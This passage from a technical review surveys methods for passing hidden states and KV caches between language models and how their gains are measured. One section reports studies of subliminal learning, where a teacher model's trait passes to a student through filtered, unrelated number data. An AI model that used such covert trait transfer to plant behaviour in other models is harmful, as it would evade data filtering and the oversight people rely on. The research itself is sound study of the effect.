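Later work suggests that the main benefit is speed. In *Thought Blocks*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small module to write a block of cache entries in one pass instead of producing thoughts one after another. Their system was 8.6 times as fast as agents that exchanged text and 0.15 points less accurate. Compared with step-by-step latent messages, it was 2.5 times as fast and 0.72 points less accurate. If both averages cover the same tests, the step-by-step messages were only about 0.6 points more accurate than text.

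### Training a relative to read hidden states

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Interlat, which passes hidden states from an instruction-tuned model to a receiver that starts as the base model of the same family. While the sender writes a plan, Interlat records the sender's final-layer hidden state before each token. A small adapter converts these states, which then enter the receiver between two special markers, in place of the embeddings of a written plan. A final hidden state usually contains the same information as the next-token probabilities, so the receiver gets roughly the full set of probabilities behind each token of the plan.

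Unlike the methods for copies, Interlat trains the receiver as well as the adapter. The training rewards the receiver for acting correctly and for responding differently when the message comes from another task. It also keeps the receiver's predictions close to those the written plan would produce. At first the receiver could barely use the vectors, so Du and colleagues replaced a varying share of them with the plan's token embeddings. Without this mixing, success on familiar tasks fell from 70% to 33%, and without the adapter it fell to 4%.

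The main test was ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out tasks through text commands. Du and colleagues trained receivers of the same kind on written plans, and the table compares them with Interlat.

| Receiver | Seen tasks, hidden states | Seen tasks, written plan | Unseen tasks, hidden states | Unseen tasks, written plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 67.1% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
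| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 61.2% | 57.9% | 57.5% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 69.4% | 70.9% | 70.8% |

Hidden states had a clear advantage on unseen tasks only for the smallest model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, written plans scored higher overall (38.4% against 36.9%), and hidden states scored higher only at the hardest level (15.8% against 15.1%).

Du and colleagues also trained a model to produce much shorter messages. Cutting the message to eight vectors reduced the time to produce it from 9.19 to 0.20 seconds. But with these short messages, the 7B receiver did only slightly better on seen tasks than a version trained without any plan (66.4% success against 65.7%), and it did worse on unseen ones (60.5% against 62.7%).

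### Reusing a cache after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can load its relative's cache without any training, because the two have the same architecture. But the receiver then applies its queries to keys and values computed with slightly different weights. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested eight pairs of models, each pair derived from a common base model. They used tasks on which the receiver was better than the sender, so that any damage to the receiver's abilities would show.

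When the receiver reused the whole cache, it did better than the sender alone, but much worse than when it read the text itself. On HotpotQA, where answering a question requires facts from several documents, most pairs lost more than half their score. The damage came from only a few layers. When the receiver reused one layer at a time and recomputed the rest, an average of 11% of layers lowered the score by more than 10%. These layers varied with the pair of models, but hardly with the text.

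Recomputing only the sensitive layers does not work well. To recompute a layer, the receiver needs the hidden state of every token entering that layer. If it has loaded the layers below from the cache, it has not computed these states and must take them from the sender too. The sender's states differ slightly from those the receiver would have computed, and the error spreads through the layers that follow. Every switch from loading to recomputing adds another such error, so if the sensitive layers are 16 to 18, 20, and 25 to 27, it is better to recompute everything from 16 to 27 in one block.

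DroidSpeak chooses a block of layers for each pair of models by testing candidates on 50 sample texts. The receiver recomputes that block and loads the sender's states for the other layers. This could cut the delay before it started answering by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1, compared with processing the whole text itself, with little loss of quality. In one test, a block chosen on one dataset worked almost as well on another, with scores at most 4 points lower.

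Liu and colleagues use the cache to save time, and it gives the receiver no information beyond what the text contains. The survey *Beyond Tokens* separates such reuse from messages meant to improve an answer, and lists LRAgent and RelayCaching among more recent systems that pass caches between agents. The important result for closely related models is that most layers of a fine-tuned model can use a relative's keys and values without an adapter. Fine-tuning apparently leaves the coordinates in those layers largely intact.

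### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Shared ancestry also affects what one model can learn from another's text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student had the same base model, but generally not when they had different ones.

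A short calculation shows why a common starting point could matter. Suppose both models start with weights θ, and the teacher has acquired its trait through a small change Δ. Let J be the matrix describing how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The inner product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the step therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or leaves them unchanged if JΔ is zero.

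In the experiments with numbers, the teacher has an instruction instead of changed weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises research that found that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning.

This compatibility differs from the kind that caches require. A copy of the student with its neurons in another order could not read the teacher's cache, but it would acquire the trait just as easily, because training would make the same changes in the new order. Acquiring the trait probably depends on both models having the same accidental connections, for example between cats and certain numbers.

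Several experiments confirm that the effect is weak or absent between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions and found no transfer. With a Qwen teacher, for example, the OLMo student named cats in 1.7% of answers, compared with 1.5% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher that was very good at counting letters and trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model improved at counting letters. But a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on an ordinary teacher's answers. Direct training on the task could raise the Nemotron model's score to 80.9%.

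However, the more recent *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture, and found that teacher and student need not share any of them for subliminal learning to occur. The effect was much weaker across model families in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), which trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000. Smaller experiments could easily miss an effect that weak.

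Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. The effect was strongest when this addition was of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* disputes that LoRA is necessary. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also largely disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. One Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt stayed the same, but in only 13% when tested without a system prompt, against 9% before training. Nief and colleagues found no effect even between copies of Llama 3.1, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that two models are unrelated.

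## Passing states between separately trained language models

Separately trained language models cannot use each other's caches directly, as copies of one model can, even if the caches have the same shape. Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, tried this with two 200-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. When one model continued a text from the other's raw cache, its loss was 4.94, compared with 3.09 from its own cache. It typically gave the correct next token only about a sixth as much probability.

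An adapter therefore has to convert the cache first. Several groups have built adapters for models that differ in almost every respect, and most report that the models answer better this way than when they exchange text. But some of their experiments suggest that much of the improvement does not come from the sender.

### What an adapter has to reconcile

A cache's shape depends on how many layers the model has, how many heads in each layer store keys and values, and how long each head's vectors are. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) notes that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B match on all three, with 36 layers, 8 heads per layer and vectors of length 128. Qwen3-0.6B has the same number of heads per layer and the same vector length but only 28 layers, so it stores 57,344 numbers for each token, compared with 73,728 for the two larger models. (The figure in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.)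 Adapters that pass hidden states instead of caches must convert between the models' widths.

If the tokenizers differ, the adapter also has to match the sender's tokens to the receiver's. Position is easier to handle. If the models encode position by rotating their keys, an adapter can undo the sender's rotation, convert the key and apply the receiver's rotation for the new position.

The adapter's task also depends on what text the receiver has already processed. If both models have processed the same question, the adapter can combine their caches token by token. If the receiver has not processed the text, the converted cache has to replace the one it would have computed itself. If the models have processed different documents, their tokens don't correspond, and the adapter has to condense the sender's document into a form that the receiver can use at any position.

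### Cache-to-Cache, step by step

The best-known adapter, from *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), is for two models that have read the same question. Fu, Min and colleagues first checked whether a better cache of the same length could improve a model's answers. They gave a model worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' cache entries and kept only the question's. Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 58.4% when the model was given no examples and 63.4% when it kept their entries. A question's entries can therefore hold useful information from outside the question, and such information might also come from another model.

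Cache-to-Cache adds such information in six steps:

1. The sender and the receiver both read the question, and each builds its own cache.
2. The adapter matches tokens by their strings. It turns each of the receiver's tokens back into text and splits that text with the sender's tokenizer. If the receiver has one token for "unbelievable" and the sender splits it into "unbel", "iev" and "able", the adapter uses the sender's entry for the longest piece, "unbel".
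3. It matches layers from the last backwards. If the receiver has 28 layers and the sender 24, it pairs layer 28 with layer 24, layer 27 with layer 23, and so on down to layer 5 with layer 1. The receiver's first four layers get nothing.
4. For each matched token and layer, a small network takes both models' entries and computes a change, Δ, to the receiver's entry. Keys and values have separate networks.
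5. The adapter computes a weight α for each head, which depends on the input, and has a gate g for each layer. After training, every gate is either 0 or 1, so some layers take in nothing from the sender.
6. The receiver's entry C becomes C + g(α ⊙ Δ), where ⊙ multiplies each head's part of the change by that head's weight. The receiver then writes its answer from the new cache.

Fu and colleagues kept both models frozen and trained the adapter on 500,000 examples of instructions and responses to increase the probability that the receiver gives to the correct response. The training does not require the new cache to resemble one that either model would normally produce. The same kind of task training allowed stitched image networks to give correct answers from states unlike their own.

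The first version of the paper reports results for Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the receiver alone answered 41.0% correctly and the sender alone 42.1%. Accuracy rose to 49.5% when the sender wrote an analysis of each question for the receiver to read, and to 54.5% with Cache-to-Cache. Cache-to-Cache was also faster, taking 0.36 seconds per answer instead of 1.00, because the sender did not have to write anything.

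The version published at the ICLR 2026 conference is the better source for the overall results. In it, Fu, Min and colleagues (2026) report that average accuracy was 6.4% to 14.2% higher than for individual models and about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than with text, while answers came 2.5 times as fast. The accuracy gains appear to be in percentage points, as in the first version.

The first version also reports that average accuracy on four tests fell to 20.7%, worse than guessing among four options, when the receiver had to rely on the converted cache without its own. Adding the change to the receiver's own cache raised accuracy to 44.9%, and the gates raised it to 48.0%. Cache-to-Cache can therefore supplement the receiver's own cache but cannot replace it. Its advantage over communicating in text shrank from 7.2 points on documents of up to 4,000 tokens to 0.8 points on those above 8,000.

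### How much of the gain comes from the sender

Another experiment in the first version helps separate the sender's contribution from the effect of training. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the receiver on the same data without a sender. They also trained an adapter with a second copy of Qwen3-0.6B as the sender. This copy had the same weights as the receiver and read the same question, so it could not provide any information that the receiver lacked.

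| What the receiver gets | ARC-Challenge | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.0% | 37.0% |
| Nothing, but after fine-tuning | 47.7% | 41.5% |
| Text from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| Cache from a copy of itself | 52.5% | 46.4% |
| Cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 54.5% | 48.0% |

The full method gained 11.0 points on average, and the version that replaced the other model with a copy of the receiver gained 9.5. About 86% of the improvement therefore required only a trained adapter and a second use of the receiver's own states. At most 1.5 points came from combining two different models. The version with a copy also beat text from the other model by 3.8 points. This suggests that the comparison with text is uneven, because the models that exchanged text had no additional training.

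Fu and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as a sign that the two models understand the questions in complementary ways. That may be right, and a more knowledgeable sender may contribute more. In their tests, gains generally grew with the size of the sender, and they grew faster with caches than with text. But higher accuracy alone does not prove that the sender's content reached the receiver. Proving that requires a control, such as sending a mismatched message.

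### Smaller adapters and different documents

For this pair of small models, the Cache-to-Cache adapter takes up 956 megabytes, almost as much as one of the models. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) made it much smaller in *Latent Cache Flow*. Their adapter processes a token's keys and values together, since both come from the same hidden state, and compresses them to, for example, 128 numbers. They also removed the adapter from layers whose gates had nearly closed during training.

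With the same two models, a 39-megabyte adapter averaged 31.9% on four multiple-choice tests, compared with 29.1% for Cache-to-Cache and 23.6% for the receiver alone. Keeping only nine of the 28 layers reduced the adapter to 13 megabytes and the score to 31.3%, so the receiver's gains apparently require little adapter capacity. A channel of 512 numbers did worse than one of 256, perhaps because the larger adapter overfitted.

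Rossi and colleagues also built LCF-X, a version for models that have read different documents. It divides the sender's document into passages, and in each layer a learned query selects what to keep from each passage. A second query combines the results into one summary for each head. The adapter uses this summary at every position of the receiver's cache, so no tokens have to match.

The test of LCF-X on HotpotQA divided the evidence for each question between the two models. The sender and the receiver each got five paragraphs, only one of which was relevant. The scores below are F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and the share of answers that match exactly.

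| What the receiver has | F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Its own five paragraphs | 24.6 | 14.5% |
| All ten paragraphs | 30.0 | 16.8% |
| Its own five and a written message | 32.7 | 20.5% |
| Its own five and the cache summary | 35.1 | 25.3% |

Surprisingly, a short summary of five paragraphs helped more than the paragraphs themselves. Irrelevant paragraphs may easily distract a small model, which would also explain why the written message did better than the full text. But Rossi and colleagues trained the adapter on HotpotQA questions, so it may have steered the receiver toward the expected answer length and phrasing. The large gain in exact matches fits this explanation. Both models were also copies of Qwen3-0.6B, so the test did not require translating between different models.

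Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, extended the idea to models from different families. Their system, XKV, summarises both the sender's and the receiver's caches, whereas in LCF-X the sender's summary is the same whatever the receiver's cache contains. A learned map converts the sender's layers to the receiver's number of layers, and a small network combines the summaries into one memory vector for each of the receiver's layers. Every position in the receiver's cache then retrieves its own mixture from this memory, so the token for a person's name can be updated differently from the token for a date.

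The tests of XKV covered all nine combinations of Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B as sender and receiver, on five sets of questions, with the evidence divided between the two models. XKV averaged 52.4, compared with 49.8 for an extended LCF-X and 48.9 for text, and it was 6.8 times as fast as text. Text was still better in some cases. When Qwen sent to Gemma, text scored 65.8% on QASC, a set of science questions, and XKV scored 55.1%. When Llama sent to Gemma, text had the higher average across all five sets.

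The individual results also show that the choice of sender hardly affected XKV's scores. These are the F1 scores on HotpotQA:

| Receiver | Medium | Qwen3-0.6B as sender | Gemma-3-1B as sender | Llama-3.2-3B as sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | text | 27.1 | 25.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | XKV | 40.7 | 41.0 | 40.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | text | 34.0 | 33.1 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | XKV | 34.7 | 34.4 | 35.0 |
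| Llama-3.2-3B | text | 44.0 | 44.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | XKV | 55.0 | 55.1 | 55.7 |

Replacing Qwen with Llama as the sender raised the text scores by 6 to 8 points, presumably because a larger model writes better messages, but raised XKV's scores by less than one point. Even the smallest sender may store everything that XKV's small memory can hold. The same pattern would also appear if the adapter mainly taught the receiver to answer such questions from its own half of the evidence. Training the same adapter without a sender would help distinguish these explanations.

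### Names and rare words

A summary made of vectors may preserve what happened in a document but lose who was involved. If two documents are identical except that one names a company's founder as Alice Moreau and the other as Alice Moreno, an adapter may turn them into almost the same vectors, although the receiver needs different tokens to write the two names. *XBRIDGE* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the entity grounding problem. When the receiver saw only the question and had to get everything else from the sender's hidden states, its F1 was only about 30.

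XBridge sends the document's words along with the sender's hidden states. It converts every token of the sender's document into the receiver's vocabulary and places the resulting embeddings in front of the question. Small trained modules at four of the receiver's layers also let the receiver look up information in the sender's final hidden states. Both models stay frozen, and the modules have 264 million parameters.

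| What the receiver gets | Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 20.8 | 10.4 |
| A message written by the sender | 41.8 | 47.6 |
| The whole document as text | 55.2 | 61.2 |
| XBridge | 63.2 | 61.9 |

These are average F1 scores for seven tasks. Yang and colleagues emphasise XBridge's large advantage over the written message. Because XBridge gives the receiver the whole document in the receiver's own tokens, the fairer comparison is with the whole document as text. XBridge scored 8.0 points higher than the full text in one direction but only 0.7 higher in the other, where it was worse on four of the seven tasks. XBridge's modules were also trained on examples from all seven tasks, while the model that read plain text was not. The results are therefore better evidence that exact words matter than that hidden states can replace them.

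### Skipping the receiver's reading

In Cache-to-Cache, the receiving model still has to process the whole prompt. For a long document, skipping this step would provide most of the possible saving, but the converted cache would then have to be good enough to use on its own.

In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) tested whether a linear map is enough to transfer keys and values between models of different sizes from one family. They removed the position rotation from the keys, then used ridge regression to predict the receiver's keys and values from those in several of the sender's layers. Fitting the map required only 500 texts of 1,024 tokens. Between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the best single layer explained 56% of the variance in the receiver's keys and 32% in its values. Using several layers together raised these figures to 79%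 and 65%.

The receiver's accuracy with a converted cache varied widely. The table shows this accuracy as a share of the receiver's accuracy after reading the text itself.

| Sender and receiver | Average of five tests | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 88% | 69% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 8B | 76% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 73% | 18% |
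| Ministral 3, 3B to 14B | 44% | 3% |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 42% | 2% |

The averages are inflated because four of the five tests are multiple-choice, so a model can score on them by guessing. In GSM8K, the model has to work out a number, and only the first pair did this almost as well as before. The figures also don't show whether the large receiver still outperformed the small sender. If it didn't, there would be little reason to switch models.

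A closer match between the converted cache and the real one did not predict a better outcome. Across twelve transfers, the share of variance explained had a correlation of −0.20 with the accuracy retained on one of the tests, while the similarity of the attention layers' outputs had a correlation of +0.57. As with CKA, a small error can be harmful if it affects something the receiving model depends on.

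Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs*, addressed the harder case of models from different families. Their method, HeteroFold, matches tokens by where they end in the text. If "unbelievable" is one token in the receiver but several in the sender, the last being "able", HeteroFold uses the sender's cache entry for "able", because the sender has processed the whole word only at that point. If no sender token ends at the same place, it uses the entry at the last earlier position where tokens in both models end. Pairing tokens by their number in the sequence instead reduced the F1 score on HotpotQA from 50.3 to 0.7 in one direction of transfer.

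HeteroFold then combines entries from three of the sender's layers and converts them with a matrix

A = Σ_X^(−1/2) R Σ_Y^(1/2),

where Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices of the sender's and the receiver's entries. The first factor removes the scales and correlations of the sender's entries, R aligns them with the receiver's as in the Procrustes problem, and the last factor gives them the receiver's scales and correlations.

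Least squares, by contrast, produces entries that vary too little. If it explains half the variance in the real keys, its predictions have only half their variance. The attention scores then differ less from one another, so the receiver may spread its attention over too many tokens. Yun and colleagues found that ridge regression gave a smaller error in the cache than HeteroFold but disturbed the receiver's attention more.

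Finally, they adjusted the maps to bring the receiver's attention and outputs closer to those it would have had after reading the text. The adjusted maps are still linear, apart from a fixed offset. The table compares the results with those of the same receiver reading the original prompt.

| Sender and receiver | HotpotQA, cache | HotpotQA, text | GSM8K, cache | GSM8K, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
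| Ministral-3-14B to Qwen3-4B | 52.7 | 56.1 | 89% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-4B | 49.4 | 56.1 | 71% | 90% |
| Ministral-3-14B to Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 63% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.1-8B | 38.5 | 57.5 | 55% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B to Ministral-3-14B | 42.7 | 64.6 | 77% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Ministral-3-14B | 39.0 | 64.6 | 72% | 95% |

Only the first pair scored nearly as well on both tests as it did with text. The others lost 7 to 26 points on HotpotQA and 17 to 31 on GSM8K. But for a prompt of about 32,000 tokens, the receiver was ready to answer 10.7 times as fast as when it processed the prompt itself, not counting the time the sender had spent processing it.

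These results are nevertheless among the best evidence that models from different families can exchange the content of a text. The receiver had not seen the prompt, and Yun and colleagues fitted the maps without any correct answers, so the adapter could not simply have learned the tasks. In one case, the sender may also have passed on some of its greater ability. Llama answered 90% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly with Ministral's cache, compared with 83% when it read the questions itself. But Qwen3-4B's cache lowered Llama's score to 79%, even though Qwen3-4B scored 88% on its own.

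Yun and colleagues also tested messages that models wrote during a discussion. In each of 65 tasks, three or four models had different facts and had to combine them to find the answer. Accuracy rose from 11.5% before the discussion to 29.2% with text and 30.6% with converted caches. With only 65 tasks, the difference between text and caches is too small to show an advantage for either.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, trained several translators and a small network that chooses among them for each token, instead of using one map for all tokens. In an experiment with GPT-2, they found that converting layers in the middle worked best. Converting a block of early layers let errors spread through the rest of the network, while converting late layers left the network little chance to correct them.

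Among Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the method kept 95% of the accuracy the receivers had after reading the text. On questions whose answers are phrases from the text, average F1 was even higher than with text. But F1 also rose, from 0.44 to 0.53, when Llama sent states to another copy of itself. The sender had no advantage over the receiver in that case, so the adapter had probably improved the form of the answers.

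### Connecting more than two models

Most of these adapters work in one direction between one pair of models, so connecting ten models in every direction takes 10 × 9 = 90 adapters. With a shared space, like the one Kim and colleagues built for probes, each model needs only two adapters, or 20 in all.

Dery and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a shared space for caches. Each adapter is a small transformer that either combines all layers of a model's cache into one vector per token or reconstructs the layers from that vector. During training, one model reads the beginning of a text, and another predicts the rest from the converted cache. Predictions became worse when the researchers also required the converted cache to match the receiving model's own cache.

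They first connected three models with different random starting weights, then added a fourth without changing the existing adapters. They trained the fourth model's two adapters using only two of the original three models. It could still exchange caches with the third in both directions, with only slightly worse predictions. This is good evidence that the space is shared, because no adapter had been trained for that connection.

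Dery and colleagues also used the space to transfer learned skills between models in the form of soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that researchers train to make a model perform a task, in place of written instructions. On 200 new tasks, soft prompts trained for one model and converted for another worked much better than random prompts and almost as well as prompts trained directly for the second model.

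However, the experiments used small Gemma-2 models with the same vocabulary, and the adapters were large relative to the models. For two models of 200 million parameters, the adapters had between 238 and 645 million parameters in total. Some translated caches led to better predictions than the receiver's own cache, but so did some of a model's own caches after they were converted to the shared space and back. As with Cache-to-Cache, the additional trained parts seem to help even without a second model.

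Lee and colleagues tried the shared-space method on models from different families, and it performed badly. Accuracy was 36% when states were passed from Llama to Qwen, compared with 72% when Qwen was given the text directly. However, their version scored 0% even between two copies of Llama, which suggests a fault in the setup and weakens the evidence against the method.

Replacing a model also takes less retraining with a shared space. If one of ten models changes so much that its adapters stop working, a system with direct connections has to retrain 18 adapters, nine for sending and nine for receiving, while a system with a shared space has to retrain only two. Rossi and colleagues needed about 4.5 hours on one graphics card to train an adapter for their two small models. At that rate, training the 90 adapters needed to connect ten models directly would take about 17 days on one card. Larger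 models would take longer because most of the training time goes into running the models.

Whether an update breaks an adapter probably depends on how much it changes the model. After light fine-tuning, most of a model's layers can still use caches from closely related models, so an old adapter might need only minor changes. A new version trained from scratch would need new adapters, and possibly a new way of matching tokens.

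A system may also need fewer connections if not every model has to send states to every other. *From Recursion to Convolution* (2026), by a team at Huawei, describes a system that passes hidden states between frozen models of different widths, using a separate trained link for each active connection. It reports 5% better performance on a set of competition mathematics problems than an earlier system that also exchanged hidden states. That comparison does not show whether either system performed better than models exchanging text.

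### Small models and no reported products

Most tests of passing states between model families used models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the HeteroFold experiments had 14 billion. Kimi K2, an open model released by Moonshot in 2025, has about a trillion, though it uses only about 32 billion for each token. Companies rarely publish the sizes of the strongest systems, but the gap between those systems and the tested models is probably at least as large.

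The largest model in the Nvidia experiments had 70 billion parameters, but it was paired only with a model from its own family, and that pair kept just 18% of its accuracy on GSM8K. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passed hidden states between agents based on Qwen3-32B, but all the agents in a run had the same weights. Neither study tested passing states between large models from different developers.

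It is hard to predict how the results would change with model size. If more capable models become more alike, adapters between them might be simpler. But stronger receivers have less to gain. A model that answers 41% of multiple-choice science questions correctly has far more room to improve than one that answers nearly all of them correctly. Fu and colleagues found smaller improvements for larger receivers, which did better on their own and already knew more of what the sender knew.

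None of these studies reports using its method in a product. Liu and colleagues, who developed XKV, write that deployed systems pass evidence between models almost exclusively as natural language. There is some commercial interest. Nvidia intends its method for services that switch between models during a conversation, and Rossi and colleagues have applied for a patent. But converting caches requires access to both models' internal states, which companies that sell their models through a text interface normally do not provide. Exchanging states between different developers' closed models would therefore require the developers' cooperation as well as a working adapter.

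## Checking that the receiver uses what was sent

An adapter can make a receiver more accurate without passing on anything the sender computed. Training adjusts the adapter to make correct answers more likely, and it can do this by producing vectors that help with every question but carry no information about the current one. Suppose a small model can work out the answers to 60% of a set of multiple-choice questions but scores only 40% because it often replies with a sentence where the scorer expects a letter. An adapter that makes it reply with a letter raises its score by 20 points, regardless of what the sender has read. Stitched image networks have a similar weakness.

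To find out where an improvement comes from, researchers can keep the receiver and the question the same and change only the message.

### What to send instead

| What the receiver gets | How researchers produce it | What the right message's advantage over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No message | The receiver answers alone | The system gain, including any effect of training the adapter |
| A mismatched message | The sender processes a different question | The pairing gain, which depends on the message belonging to the question |
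| A constant message | The receiver gets the same vectors for every question, in training and in the test | What the sender adds to training alone |
| A self-generated message | The receiver produces the message itself, with the same amount of computation | What a separate sender adds |

For the mismatched condition, researchers usually shuffle the messages so that each question is paired with a message meant for a different question. The receiver then sees the same collection of messages in both conditions, and only the pairing differs. Random numbers are a poor substitute. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave receivers random caches with the same mean and spread as real ones, and accuracy fell to almost zero, so nearly any real cache would look informative by comparison.

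The pairing gain can also mislead, because

pairing gain = system gain + (accuracy with no message − accuracy with a mismatched message).

The term in brackets is the harm that a wrong message does. If a receiver scores 40% alone, 41% with the right message and 10% with a mismatched one, the pairing gain is 31 points. The receiver's output clearly depends on which message it gets, but the right message raises its score by only one point.

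### Gains that survive the wrong message

Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, ran this test on Cache-to-Cache, which merges a converted version of the sender's cache into the receiver's. They used its developers' published adapter for sending from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B. Of the three sets of questions, MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge and the other two are about science.

| Test | No message | Mismatched message | Right message | System gain | Pairing gain |
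|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 30.63% | 43.39% | 42.92% | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| OpenBookQA | 39.20% | 52.60% | 52.60% | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.08% | 54.10% | 54.52% | 15.44 | 0.42 |

The connection raised accuracy on MMLU-Redux by 12.29 points, but the receiver was slightly less accurate with messages from the question it was answering than with messages from other questions.

These figures have no error margins, so Wu and colleagues also trained adapters themselves. They tested three stages of training for the same pair, and one adapter from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-0.5B, on five sets of questions each. In 13 of the 20 cases, the 95% interval for the pairing gain contained zero. Of the other seven gains, four were positive and three were negative. The largest was 2.80 points, with Llama as the sender. For the last stage of training, the pairing gains on four tests match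 those of the published adapter to two decimals, so the two may be the same adapter, which weakens this check.

A better sender hardly helped either. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, Wu and colleagues tried senders with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The senders' own accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose by 29.85 points with size, but the receiver's rose by only 3.54. These results agree with Fu and colleagues' earlier experiment, where a copy of the receiver worked almost as well as a different sender.

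### Sending the states behind a drafted answer

Cache-to-Cache sends the cache entries for the question. These entries stay the same when the sender goes on to answer, so they contain none of the work it does while answering. Draft-KV, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, sends the entries for a drafted answer instead:

1. The sender writes a short explanation and ends with the full text of the option it chooses.
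2. Draft-KV takes the keys and values of the draft's tokens from four of the sender's layers. It takes the keys before the sender rotates them to encode position.
3. For each of these layers, one matrix converts the keys and another converts the values into the receiver's format.
4. Four of the receiver's layers attend to the converted entries separately from their own cache, using the receiver's existing query weights. A trained gate for each key-value head controls how much of the result enters the residual stream.

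The receiver looks up information in the draft, so the two models' tokens do not have to match. Both models stay frozen. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, the adapter has 1.05 million parameters, while the one for Cache-to-Cache has 348 times as many.

Training has three stages. The receiver first learns to reproduce a text that it can get only from the message. It then learns to answer general requests with the help of the sender's draft, and finally to answer science questions. In the last stage, the loss for each question is

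N_right + 0.1 · max(0, N_mismatched − N_none − 0.1),

where N is the average negative log probability of the correct answer's tokens in each condition. The second term is a penalty that applies only if a mismatched message makes the correct answer clearly less likely than no message does. Without it, the pairing gain on ARC-Challenge rose from 45.90 to 47.02 points while the system gain fell, because wrong messages did more harm.

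With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 78.04% with the right message, 36.40% with a mismatched one and 37.45% with none. The mismatched message lowered accuracy by only about one point, so nearly all of the right message's advantage over it is improvement over no message. Accuracy was higher with the right message than with a mismatched one or none in all 35 combinations of models and tests in which the two models saw the same question. Better senders now helped too, as the same receiver reached only 46.11% with a sender of 0.6 billion parameters.

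The choice of states mattered in an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who trained the same kind of adapter, with a 1.7-billion-parameter sender, on the entries for the question instead of the draft. On MMLU-Redux, the receiver scored 43.59% with the right message and 43.50% with a mismatched one, so the pairing gain almost disappeared. With the draft's entries, the scores were 65.07% and 36.84%.

### Whether the receiver copies the sender's answer

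The sender's draft states its answer, so the receiver might only be copying that answer. The sender, Qwen3-8B, scored 75.04% alone on MMLU-Redux, about three points below the connected pair's 78%. When the receiver got the same draft as text, it scored 72.05%. The receiver scores only 37% alone, so most of the pair's 78% must come from the sender's answer, which could have been sent in a few words.

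The receiver does not copy every answer, though. With the 1.7-billion-parameter sender on ARC-Challenge, it correctly answered 58 of the 241 questions that the sender got wrong, and missed only 10 of the 931 that the sender got right. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the receiver uses the draft selectively. But they extracted the sender's answer from its draft, which they cut off at 512 tokens, while the receiver always had to pick an option. Some of the 58 corrections may therefore come from drafts that reasoned well but never stated a readable answer.

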